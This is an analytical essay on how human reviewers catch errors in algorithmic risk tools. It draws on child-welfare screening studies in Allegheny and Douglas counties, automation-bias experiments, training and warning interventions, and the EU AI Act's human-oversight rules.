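*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports on about 37 hours of observation and interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors at the Allegheny hotline. The researchers watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) draws on the same visits, so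 the two papers are not independent evidence. (This Cheng is not Chouldechova's co-author.) The visits took place in July 2021, more than two years after the county repaired the fault, so the researchers never saw staff handle the faulty scores.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports of maltreatment. Teams of caseworkers reviewed the family's history and the new report, then agreed whether to investigate. Some randomly chosen teams then opened a risk score from 1 to 20 and could change their decision. The transcripts show what these teams thought before they saw the score, which the Allegheny records do not. But the tool was new, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings.

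### Guessing the score

Staff in both counties made a game of guessing the score before they looked. Allegheny screeners researched a family's history, predicted the score and then ran the tool. Some also ran it twice, once with a relative left out, to see how much that person's records affected the score. The county had told them little about the model because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

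A screener who can predict the score has a second way to catch a malfunction. The veteran in the worked example compared the score with their own estimate of the risk. Someone who knows the tool well can also compare the score with what such families usually get, even if they think those scores are too high. This benefit would come from experience with the tool, and it should help screeners notice when a fault makes the tool read a parent's jail record as zero.

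But staff did not predict scores well enough to learn much from a surprising one. Those in Allegheny were right that earlier referrals and younger victims tend to raise the score. Many also believed that every extra person on a report raises it, but in the model a larger number of children lowers it. One screener said that the allegations had no effect, then added two new ones to a case and watched the score rise. Another had noticed that families with long histories sometimes got low scores, and assumed that other, unknown factors were responsible. Someone who thinks this way would see a score lowered by a false zero as another quirk of the tool.

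Douglas County caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although their tool did not use those records. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed 8 and learned that the score was 15. A colleague asked whether the family had much history and was told that it did not. The caseworker decided to "stick with 8", and the quoted exchange ends without anyone asking why the score was 15. If the 15 was an error, the caseworker corrected for it without learning that there was an error to report.

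### What staff do with a surprising score

Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that agreed with its decision, so a wrong score that supported the decision would have gone unchallenged. Teams also largely ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "very neutral", and another called such scores useless because the team had to either investigate or not. Allegheny staff also said they generally disregarded scores between about 10 and 14.

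Teams gave more attention to very high and very low scores, especially when a score conflicted with the team's judgment. Caseworkers then usually kept their decision and explained what was wrong with the score. They said the tool relied too much on past records, gave too much weight to particular factors such as alcohol, or had too little information about the family's situation. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the child welfare agency had already investigated the old concerns behind it.

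Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 led a team to look again at a child's cuts, which might have come from scratching. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable about screening out an allegation of sexual abuse, and the team alerted colleagues who were already reviewing another report about the child.

The caseworkers' criticisms may often have been fair, but they were about how the tool works in general. "It relies too much on history" could explain almost any score that looks too high, so people who believe it have little reason to ask whether the software has malfunctioned in a given case.

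One Allegheny supervisor reran the tool on a case and saw the score drop from 14 to 7, though the inputs didn't seem to have changed. Apparent malfunctions like this made some staff distrust the tool as a whole. Staff could submit comments on a score, but several said the replies mostly explained why the score was right, and some had stopped commenting. Staff may therefore have noticed bad scores during the fault without the county learning of them, although the interviews don't establish this.

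Staff wanted to see more of the information behind the score. In *Why Do I Care What’s Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) showed 12 staff members possible new designs for the tool, and the staff strongly favoured designs that would help them understand the score and give feedback on it. One screener suggested listing the three factors that most influenced the score. That might not have exposed the fault, because the list would probably have omitted a jail record that the software had read as zero. Showing every value the model had retrieved would have let screeners check each one against the file.

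### Facts the tool does not have

Most disagreements that Allegheny staff described were about things the tool could not take into account. In one case, a father's records seemed to have raised the score, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative. Screeners also discounted repeated reports from separated parents who seemed to be retaliating against each other.

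De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova suggested in 2020 that staff offset the faulty scores by checking them against other information, and Kawakami and colleagues think their own observations support this. The observations do show that staff had and used other information. But information such as a father having no contact with his child is a reason to disagree even with a correctly calculated score. Screeners could find a false zero only in the family's records, which they routinely searched before running the tool. They would therefore have known about much of the missing history whether or not the score looked odd.

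Six of the nine screeners and three of the four supervisors told Cheng and colleagues that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. Acting on this belief could have made the fault worse, because someone who thinks the tool overrates families with a long history of contact has less reason to object when one of them gets a low score.

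Most of the disagreements staff described in the interviews were about high scores, but the decision records show more correction for low scores than for high ones. This is possibly because staff must explain in writing why they dismissed a flagged referral, so they remember doing it. During the fault, they could investigate a family with a low score without any special procedure.

### Pressure to go along with the tool

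Staff sometimes followed a high score they thought was wrong. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the "mandatory" flag. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but some staff felt they had exceeded an unspoken one. A supervisor described screeners asking whether they had to assign a case for investigation when the allegation was minor but the score was high. The supervisor would talk it through with them, knowing that the office did not want to be accused of ignoring the tool.

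Hotline staff also faced pressure to screen referrals out. The caseworkers who investigate complained about being sent to families for no good reason, and they couldn't see the score that had prompted the visit. One supervisor screened out a referral with a score of 13 partly to spare them the visit.

Giving in to pressure looks the same as automation bias in the records. If a score is wrongly high and the county investigates, the supervisor may have believed the score, or may have recognised the error and decided that an override was not worth the trouble. In the second case, a more experienced supervisor would not necessarily correct more, because the supervisor already had the skill to spot the error.

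### Stated reasons and real causes

Screeners don't always know when a score has influenced them. One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from dismissing a referral to recommending an investigation after seeing a score that was high but not high enough to trigger the flag.

In 2021, Cheng and colleagues asked staff to explain decisions from 2016 to 2018. Four of the nine screeners had held their job for three years or less, so they had made few or none of those decisions. The researchers first showed staff figures on racial disparities, which may have prompted explanations that nobody had in mind when making the decisions.

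The figures have since changed. After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) recalculated, in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, what would have happened if the county had simply investigated every referral scoring 15 or more.

| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, 2016–18 (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
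| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Staff before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

Staff attributed the smaller gap partly to their adjustments for the tool's flaws. But the gap had been almost as small before they had the tool, so they could have produced it by making decisions as they had before. It is also unclear whether their decisions were more accurate than the tool's. The original analysis found the tool alone 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff, but the new analysis found it 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate.

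The Douglas County transcripts are better evidence because they record what people said at the time. But the teams criticised the score after making their initial decision, so the criticisms can explain only why they kept to that decision. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), which they take as confirmation that scores rarely changed anyone's mind.

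That test is weaker support than it seems. If caseworkers and the tool both assessed the same risk well, cases with high scores would be investigated more often even if nobody looked at the score. The lack of a relationship suggests either that they were assessing different things, such as immediate danger and the chance of removal within two years, or that there were too few cases to detect one. Given the published standard error, the odds of investigation for a score 10 points higher could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 times as high. Comparing teams that could see the score with teams that could not is a better test. According to Eiermann and colleagues, the larger trial that included these meetings found suggestive evidence that seeing the score made teams slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

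### Do veterans check different things?

Neither county's evidence can be used to compare veterans with newcomers. In Allegheny, four of the nine screeners had at least five years in the job, and four had done it without the tool. Kawakami and colleagues published these details only as totals, to protect people's identities, so readers can't tell which remarks came from veterans. In Douglas County, the researchers told speakers apart by details such as their clothing and could not follow anyone from one meeting to the next.

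Some of the checks staff described are routine, such as looking up a family's history. Others probably take practice, such as judging whether a caller is a worried grandparent or a parent trying to win a custody dispute. The routine check was enough to offset most of the fault, which would fit Cheng and Chouldechova's finding that senior and junior staff corrected about equally when scores were too low.

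The interviews also lend some support to the idea that seniors had got into the habit of accepting the tool's errors. Staff believed they disagreed with the tool less than before, because they had got used to it and given up hope of improving it. But they may have started to disagree less only after the fault.

People who learn the job with a tool may never become as skilled as those who learned without one. Gillingham reports that four decision tools tended to undermine the development of expertise among child protection staff in Queensland, Australia. The Allegheny juniors' results suggest that any such effect there was too small to stop them correcting for low scores.

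### How consultation could hide an experience advantage

Before making the final decision on a referral, Allegheny supervisors ask the screener about any gaps or mistakes in the report. All four supervisors whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had held their position for at least five years. If supervisors were as experienced during the fault, a veteran reviewed even the newest screener's referrals.

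Staff also helped each other informally. They worked in closely packed cubicles in one room, where they overheard calls and offered opinions. Cheng and colleagues saw one screener ask another to check that a referral listed the right family members, a check that can catch a wrong input. Supervisors discussed difficult cases among themselves.

This could make seniors and juniors look more alike than they are. Suppose that, working alone, seniors would correct by 20 percentage points and juniors by 10. Supervisors reconsider 60% of referrals from scratch and correct those by 16 points, whoever took the call:

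Seniors: 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 16 = 17.6

Juniors: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 16 = 13.6

If experienced screeners had a 10-point advantage over less experienced ones, it would shrink to 4 points in the final decisions. Four points is about the largest advantage consistent with the hotline results for low, unflagged scores.

Consultation may not have had such a large effect. Staff mostly consulted each other when they were unsure, so they would not have discussed a wrong score that nobody found odd. Cheng and colleagues could not tell how many referrals the informal discussions affected. Staff can also pass on mistaken beliefs about the tool to each other, and a supervisor who shares a screener's mistake will not catch it.

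The recommendations screeners made before the supervisor's review would help explain why seniors' and juniors' final decisions were similar. If seniors' recommendations corrected for wrong scores more than juniors' did, but their final decisions did not, supervisors' reviews removed the difference. If the recommendations were equally good, the reviews would not explain the similarity, although juniors might still have learned from the seniors sitting next to them.

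## Training on errors and warnings about errors compared with years of experience

Staff learn about a tool's errors through experience only if the errors are discovered, which didn't happen at the Allegheny hotline while the fault lasted. An organisation can instead show staff the errors, give them practice cases, or tell them how the tool goes wrong. These measures take hours or days, so if they work, an employer doesn't have to wait for staff to gain years of experience.

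### Meeting a tool's failures in training

Psychologists in Berlin studied this with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The system runs automatically until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. A decision aid then displays a diagnosis and advice on managing the fault. Operators can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but this takes time they also need for other tasks.

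Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to use an automated diagnostic aid and exposed some of them to rare failures during the training. The researchers measured complacency by how much of the relevant information people checked before accepting a diagnosis. Those who had seen failures checked significantly more. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants (five people) followed it, according to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Most of the five had checked too little.

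The experiment is therefore good evidence that encountering failures in training makes people check more, but five errors are too few to show whether it also stops them from following wrong advice. If half of the participants had encountered failures, and only one of the five errors had come from that half, the difference could still easily be due to chance (p = 0.32).

Manzey and colleagues ran a larger test with 88 engineering students. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the experiment was wrong. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many people followed that last diagnosis.

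| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Encountering one failure reduced the share who followed the wrong diagnosis by 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 3 to 29). The evidence is only moderately strong (p = 0.05 in an exact test), but it is consistent with the earlier finding about checking.

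An early failure also affected checking for longer than it affected trust. People who saw the aid fail early trusted it much less at first, and their trust slowly recovered as it kept giving correct diagnoses. But they kept checking 97% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% among people who saw no failure. A veteran who once saw a tool make a serious error might likewise call it reliable years later and still open the file every time.

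People who had seen a longer run of correct diagnoses were not significantly more likely to follow the wrong one. This is only weak evidence against the idea that veterans grow complacent through long use, because the longest run lasted two hours. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that in real jobs such effects develop over months and years.

### Failures of one kind teach little about another

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether what people learn from one kind of error helps them catch another. They warned all participants, again engineering students, that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check the system. For about half, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the researchers told them afterwards how well they had detected the faults. In the main session, the aid missed two faults and then gave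 a wrong diagnosis. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Warned only | Warned, and met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Did not respond in time to the first missed fault | 8 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Did not respond in time to the second missed fault | 2 of 9 | 2 of 11 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The training greatly affected how people monitored the system when the aid reported no fault, but had no detectable effect on how they checked its diagnoses. Between faults, people who had seen the aid miss faults during training looked at about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the other group. When the aid diagnosed a fault, both groups checked only about 60% of the relevant readings. Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the opposite pattern in 2006. Trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses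 more thoroughly but paid no more attention when the aid reported no fault.

Training radiologists only on a program's false alarms may therefore do little to help them catch the cancers it misses. Experience could have the same limit. A neuroradiologist recognises and dismisses false alarms every week, but hears about a missed aneurysm only if someone finds it later. If people learn about each kind of error separately, years of practice would mostly help with false alarms, where the medical experiments found the clearest advantage from experience.

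The group that was only warned also caught up after one failure. Eight of its ten members responded too late to the first missed fault, but only two of nine did the next time. They seem to have learned from the failure what the others had learned in training. People can evidently learn this on the job, and quickly, if they find out that the tool has failed. In the simulation they found out within minutes, because the life-support system went into a critical state. At the hotline, the consequences of dismissing a report about a child in danger might not have been visible for months, and nobody would have traced them to a false zero in a database query.

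### Looking without seeing

Eleven participants in Manzey and colleagues' larger test followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not checked every reading they needed. The other five had checked them all, but when the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what they had seen, four could not report it correctly. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the diagnosis implied, although the reading they had opened showed it was much too low. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

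In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 11 of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every necessary reading. People who caught the error spent longer than usual on readings that did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it did not.

This limits what an organisation can learn from logs of who opened which file. A log can identify staff who don't open the file, but not those who open it out of habit and see in it what the tool has led them to expect. Veterans may be especially prone to this, since they have had the most time to turn a check into a routine, but the Berlin participants were all new to the task, so the experiments can't show whether veterans are more prone to it.

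### Why training on failures might help veterans more

In the simulation, participants had practised interpreting the readings, which plainly contradicted every wrong diagnosis, so anyone who paid attention could find the error. Training on failures gave participants a reason to pay attention.

Many real errors take skill to recognise, and for those errors the same training should help skilled people more. The worked example with the 20-point risk scale shows why. A novice and an accurate veteran each see a score 8 points away from their own estimate. The table shows how likely each should think a malfunction is, given how often they believe the tool fails.

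| Believed failure rate | Novice | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of cases | 2% | 11% |
| 10% of cases | 16% | 57% |

If the true failure rate is 10% and training teaches both people this, the veteran will now think a malfunction more likely than not, while the novice will still reasonably think the tool is probably right. The novice can therefore do little with the knowledge. For errors of this kind, training would help experienced reviewers more, so an organisation that can train only some of its reviewers should start with the skilled ones. No experiment described here has tested this prediction.

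Training can also make people too suspicious. Trainees who see a tool fail in two cases out of ten may conclude that it fails 20% of the time when the real rate is 1%. In the Berlin simulation, extra suspicion did little more than slow participants down, because a thorough check showed whether the tool was right. Mammogram readers have no such check, so those who have become wary of the software might reject correct suggestions along with wrong ones.

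*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Manzey and Parasuraman, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results are consistent with this because they show the bias being reduced but not eliminated. Two of the 44 people who had already experienced a failure still followed the system when it next failed.

### Practice on child abuse reports

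Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023), in *Training Towards Critical Use*, studied training for the same kind of decision that Allegheny's screeners make. In a randomised online experiment, novices practised screening reports of child maltreatment with an algorithm's predictions, at a faster pace than real work allows and with nothing at stake. They came to disagree with the algorithm in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. Their explanations suggest that they used the written account of each case, which the algorithm could not use, to decide when to rely on its prediction.

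Kawakami and colleagues call this skill "critical use", the ability to weigh a prediction against knowledge that the person has and the model lacks. They chose this standard because no set of correct answers in child welfare captures everything a screener is trying to achieve. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that workers at the Allegheny hotline focused on immediate risks to a child's safety, while the model predicted indirect signs of risk over a much longer period. Feedback based on the model's target would have taught novices to predict those signs instead of assessing immediate risks.

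In a short exercise, the novices learned to disagree with the tool in a way that looks like the product of years at the hotline. But resembling veterans may not make them better at correcting errors. When unflagged scores were too low, Allegheny's senior screeners corrected them no more than juniors did. Hotline staff also held some mistaken beliefs about how the tool worked, and novices who learned to disagree as the staff did might also pick up the effects of those beliefs.

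A course that taught novices to disagree with the tool as often as veterans do, and on similar cases, might not make them better at telling right scores from wrong ones. At the imaginary office A, veterans overrode the tool more often than novices but were no better at making that distinction.

Researchers could test whether training helps people correct for errors by planting errors in the cases they judge afterward. They could take a real report, reproduce the hotline's fault by setting the mother's jail record to zero, and show some trainees the resulting score and others the right one. If practice made people investigate more often only when the score was wrong, it would have taught them to correct for the error. They could also give the same cases to experienced screeners and compare the benefit of a few hours' practice with that of years of experience.

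Practice may also improve people's judgement of the cases themselves. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, proposes using AI both to train people and to assist them afterwards. It argues that learners who start work with a more accurate understanding of the task can better evaluate each AI prediction. This matches the argument for experience in the worked example.

People who learn from an AI's predictions could also learn its mistakes. If the AI regularly mistakes one harmless feature for cancer, they may come to do the same, and their own estimates will no longer help them notice when the AI is wrong. Veterans who learned the job before the tool arrived at least made mistakes that were independent of the AI's. To keep trainees' mistakes independent too, trainers could use answers that specialists have confirmed, including some that contradict the AI.

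The passport office's specialist face examiners, who had received training and feedback, outperformed reviewers with longer service, but they may also have been more talented. The training experiments don't have this problem because participants were randomly assigned.

### Telling people that the tool can fail

The weakest form of warning is a general one, like the one the Berlin researchers gave in the experiment with missed faults. The experiment had no unwarned group, so we can't tell whether the warning helped, but most of the problem clearly remained.

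Staff who take a general warning seriously have to check every output, because it gives them no reason to doubt one more than another. Each time they find no error, the next check seems less worthwhile. With a specific warning, such as "the tool sometimes misses a parent's jail record", they know which cases to check and what to look for.

### Telling people what the tool knows

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested interventions that fall between training and a warning. They hypothesized that people average their own prediction with an algorithm's using fixed weights, and looked for ways to stop them from doing so. Participants in their online experiments forecast product demand with an algorithm's help. In one experiment, telling participants which information the algorithm used, but not how it used it, reduced prediction errors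 by 25%. In another, steering participants away from averaging and asking them to adjust the algorithm's forecast only for information it lacked reduced errors by 34%.

For example, an algorithm might forecast sales of 100 umbrellas when a shop manager expects 140. A manager who splits the difference will order 120, whatever the reason for the disagreement. Under the approach that Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend, the manager asks what information the algorithm lacks. The right order is 140 if a festival missing from the algorithm's data should add 40 sales, but 100 if the manager merely has a feeling that sales will be good.

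Many of the disagreements Allegheny staff described were about facts the tool lacked, but staff had to guess which facts those were. A list of the tool's inputs would have helped them avoid counting some facts twice and leaving others out.

But the same list could have made the hotline's fault more harmful. A screener who reads that the tool's estimate includes a mother's time in jail has good reason not to raise the estimate for it again. If a query has wrongly returned zero, the estimate omits her jail time and the screener doesn't correct for it. Someone who had never seen the list and simply judged the family as a whole would have offset part of the error. Advice to adjust only for information the algorithm lacks is sound when the algorithm's inputs are correct.

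Balakrishnan and colleagues' results therefore support telling staff what information a tool uses, but they provide little evidence about software faults. They also don't show whether veterans would benefit more than newcomers. Veterans may have more private information to add, which would make the method more useful to them, or they may already work this way and gain less from it.

### Warning professionals about specific errors

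The most useful experiment would warn some professionals but not others about a particular error, and compare veterans with newcomers in both groups. Several recent studies have some of these features, but none has all.

The baggage screeners in Huegli and colleagues (2025) received about as full a warning about the algorithm's errors as possible, along with practice and feedback. But they all received the same briefing, so the experiment can't show how much the briefing affected their performance, and the researchers did not compare screeners by experience.

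Ma and colleagues (2026) compared experts with novices and gave them written instructions that mentioned what was missing from the data, which was a warning of sorts. Most of the finished models were still circular, and only two people, both experts, realised it. The numbers are too small to establish that expertise helped, but the result suggests that people can read a warning and fail to connect it with a flaw that appears half an hour later in work that looks finished. A data scientist might make that connection more easily than a novice, because data scientists know what a missing outcome does to a model.

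In the trial that Sánchez (2026) reviewed, a language model misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. Such training mostly covers how AI systems fail in general. A physician could know that language models invent facts and still not recognise an invented fact about a rare disease.

Dell'Acqua's experiment comes closest to comparing how a warning affects recruiters with different levels of experience, since he told them how accurate their tool was. But he changed the tool along with the description, so the experiment can't show the effect of the warning alone. Chance could also explain the differences between experienced recruiters and the others.

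This gap exists partly because the experiment would have to be large. If a specific warning reduced the share of newcomers who follow a wrong output from 20% to 5%, and the share of veterans from 10% to 5%, it would help newcomers by 10 percentage points more. If each person made one decision about a wrong output, researchers would need about 270 people in each of the four groups, or more than 1,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Showing each person several wrong outputs would reduce the number needed, but people would be suspicious after the first one.

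For now, the kind of error is probably the best guide to whether a warning can make up for inexperience. Newcomers can check a jail record against the file as well as veterans can, but a newcomer who knows that the software overrates dense breast tissue may still not be able to tell which suggestions this affects.

### What the EU's rules ask of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to make effective human oversight possible (Article 14). The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26).

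Neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and to AI built into products from 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The amendment did not change the oversight duties for stand-alone systems, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

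Article 26 of the Act sets no minimum number of years of service and lists training separately from competence, so an organisation can't assume that an experienced employee needs no training. The Act doesn't stop an organisation from offering long service as evidence of competence, but that would be poor evidence in some jobs, as the Australian passport reviewers showed. A test on cases with known answers, including some where the algorithm's output is wrong, would show competence more directly.

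Article 26 does not specify what the training should contain. A slide explaining automation bias resembles the general warning that failed to protect most of the Berlin students, even if it might seem to satisfy the Act's awareness requirement. Exercises in which the tool fails, with examples of each kind of failure, have better support. The supplier is often best placed to provide these exercises, because it sees errors from every organisation that uses the system, while a single hospital or agency may see only a few.

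Authority to override a tool matters because some people recognise an error and go along with it anyway. Allegheny staff sometimes did this when they felt they had overridden the tool too often. More training or experience would not have changed those decisions, but managers could have changed them by telling staff that there was no limit on overrides.
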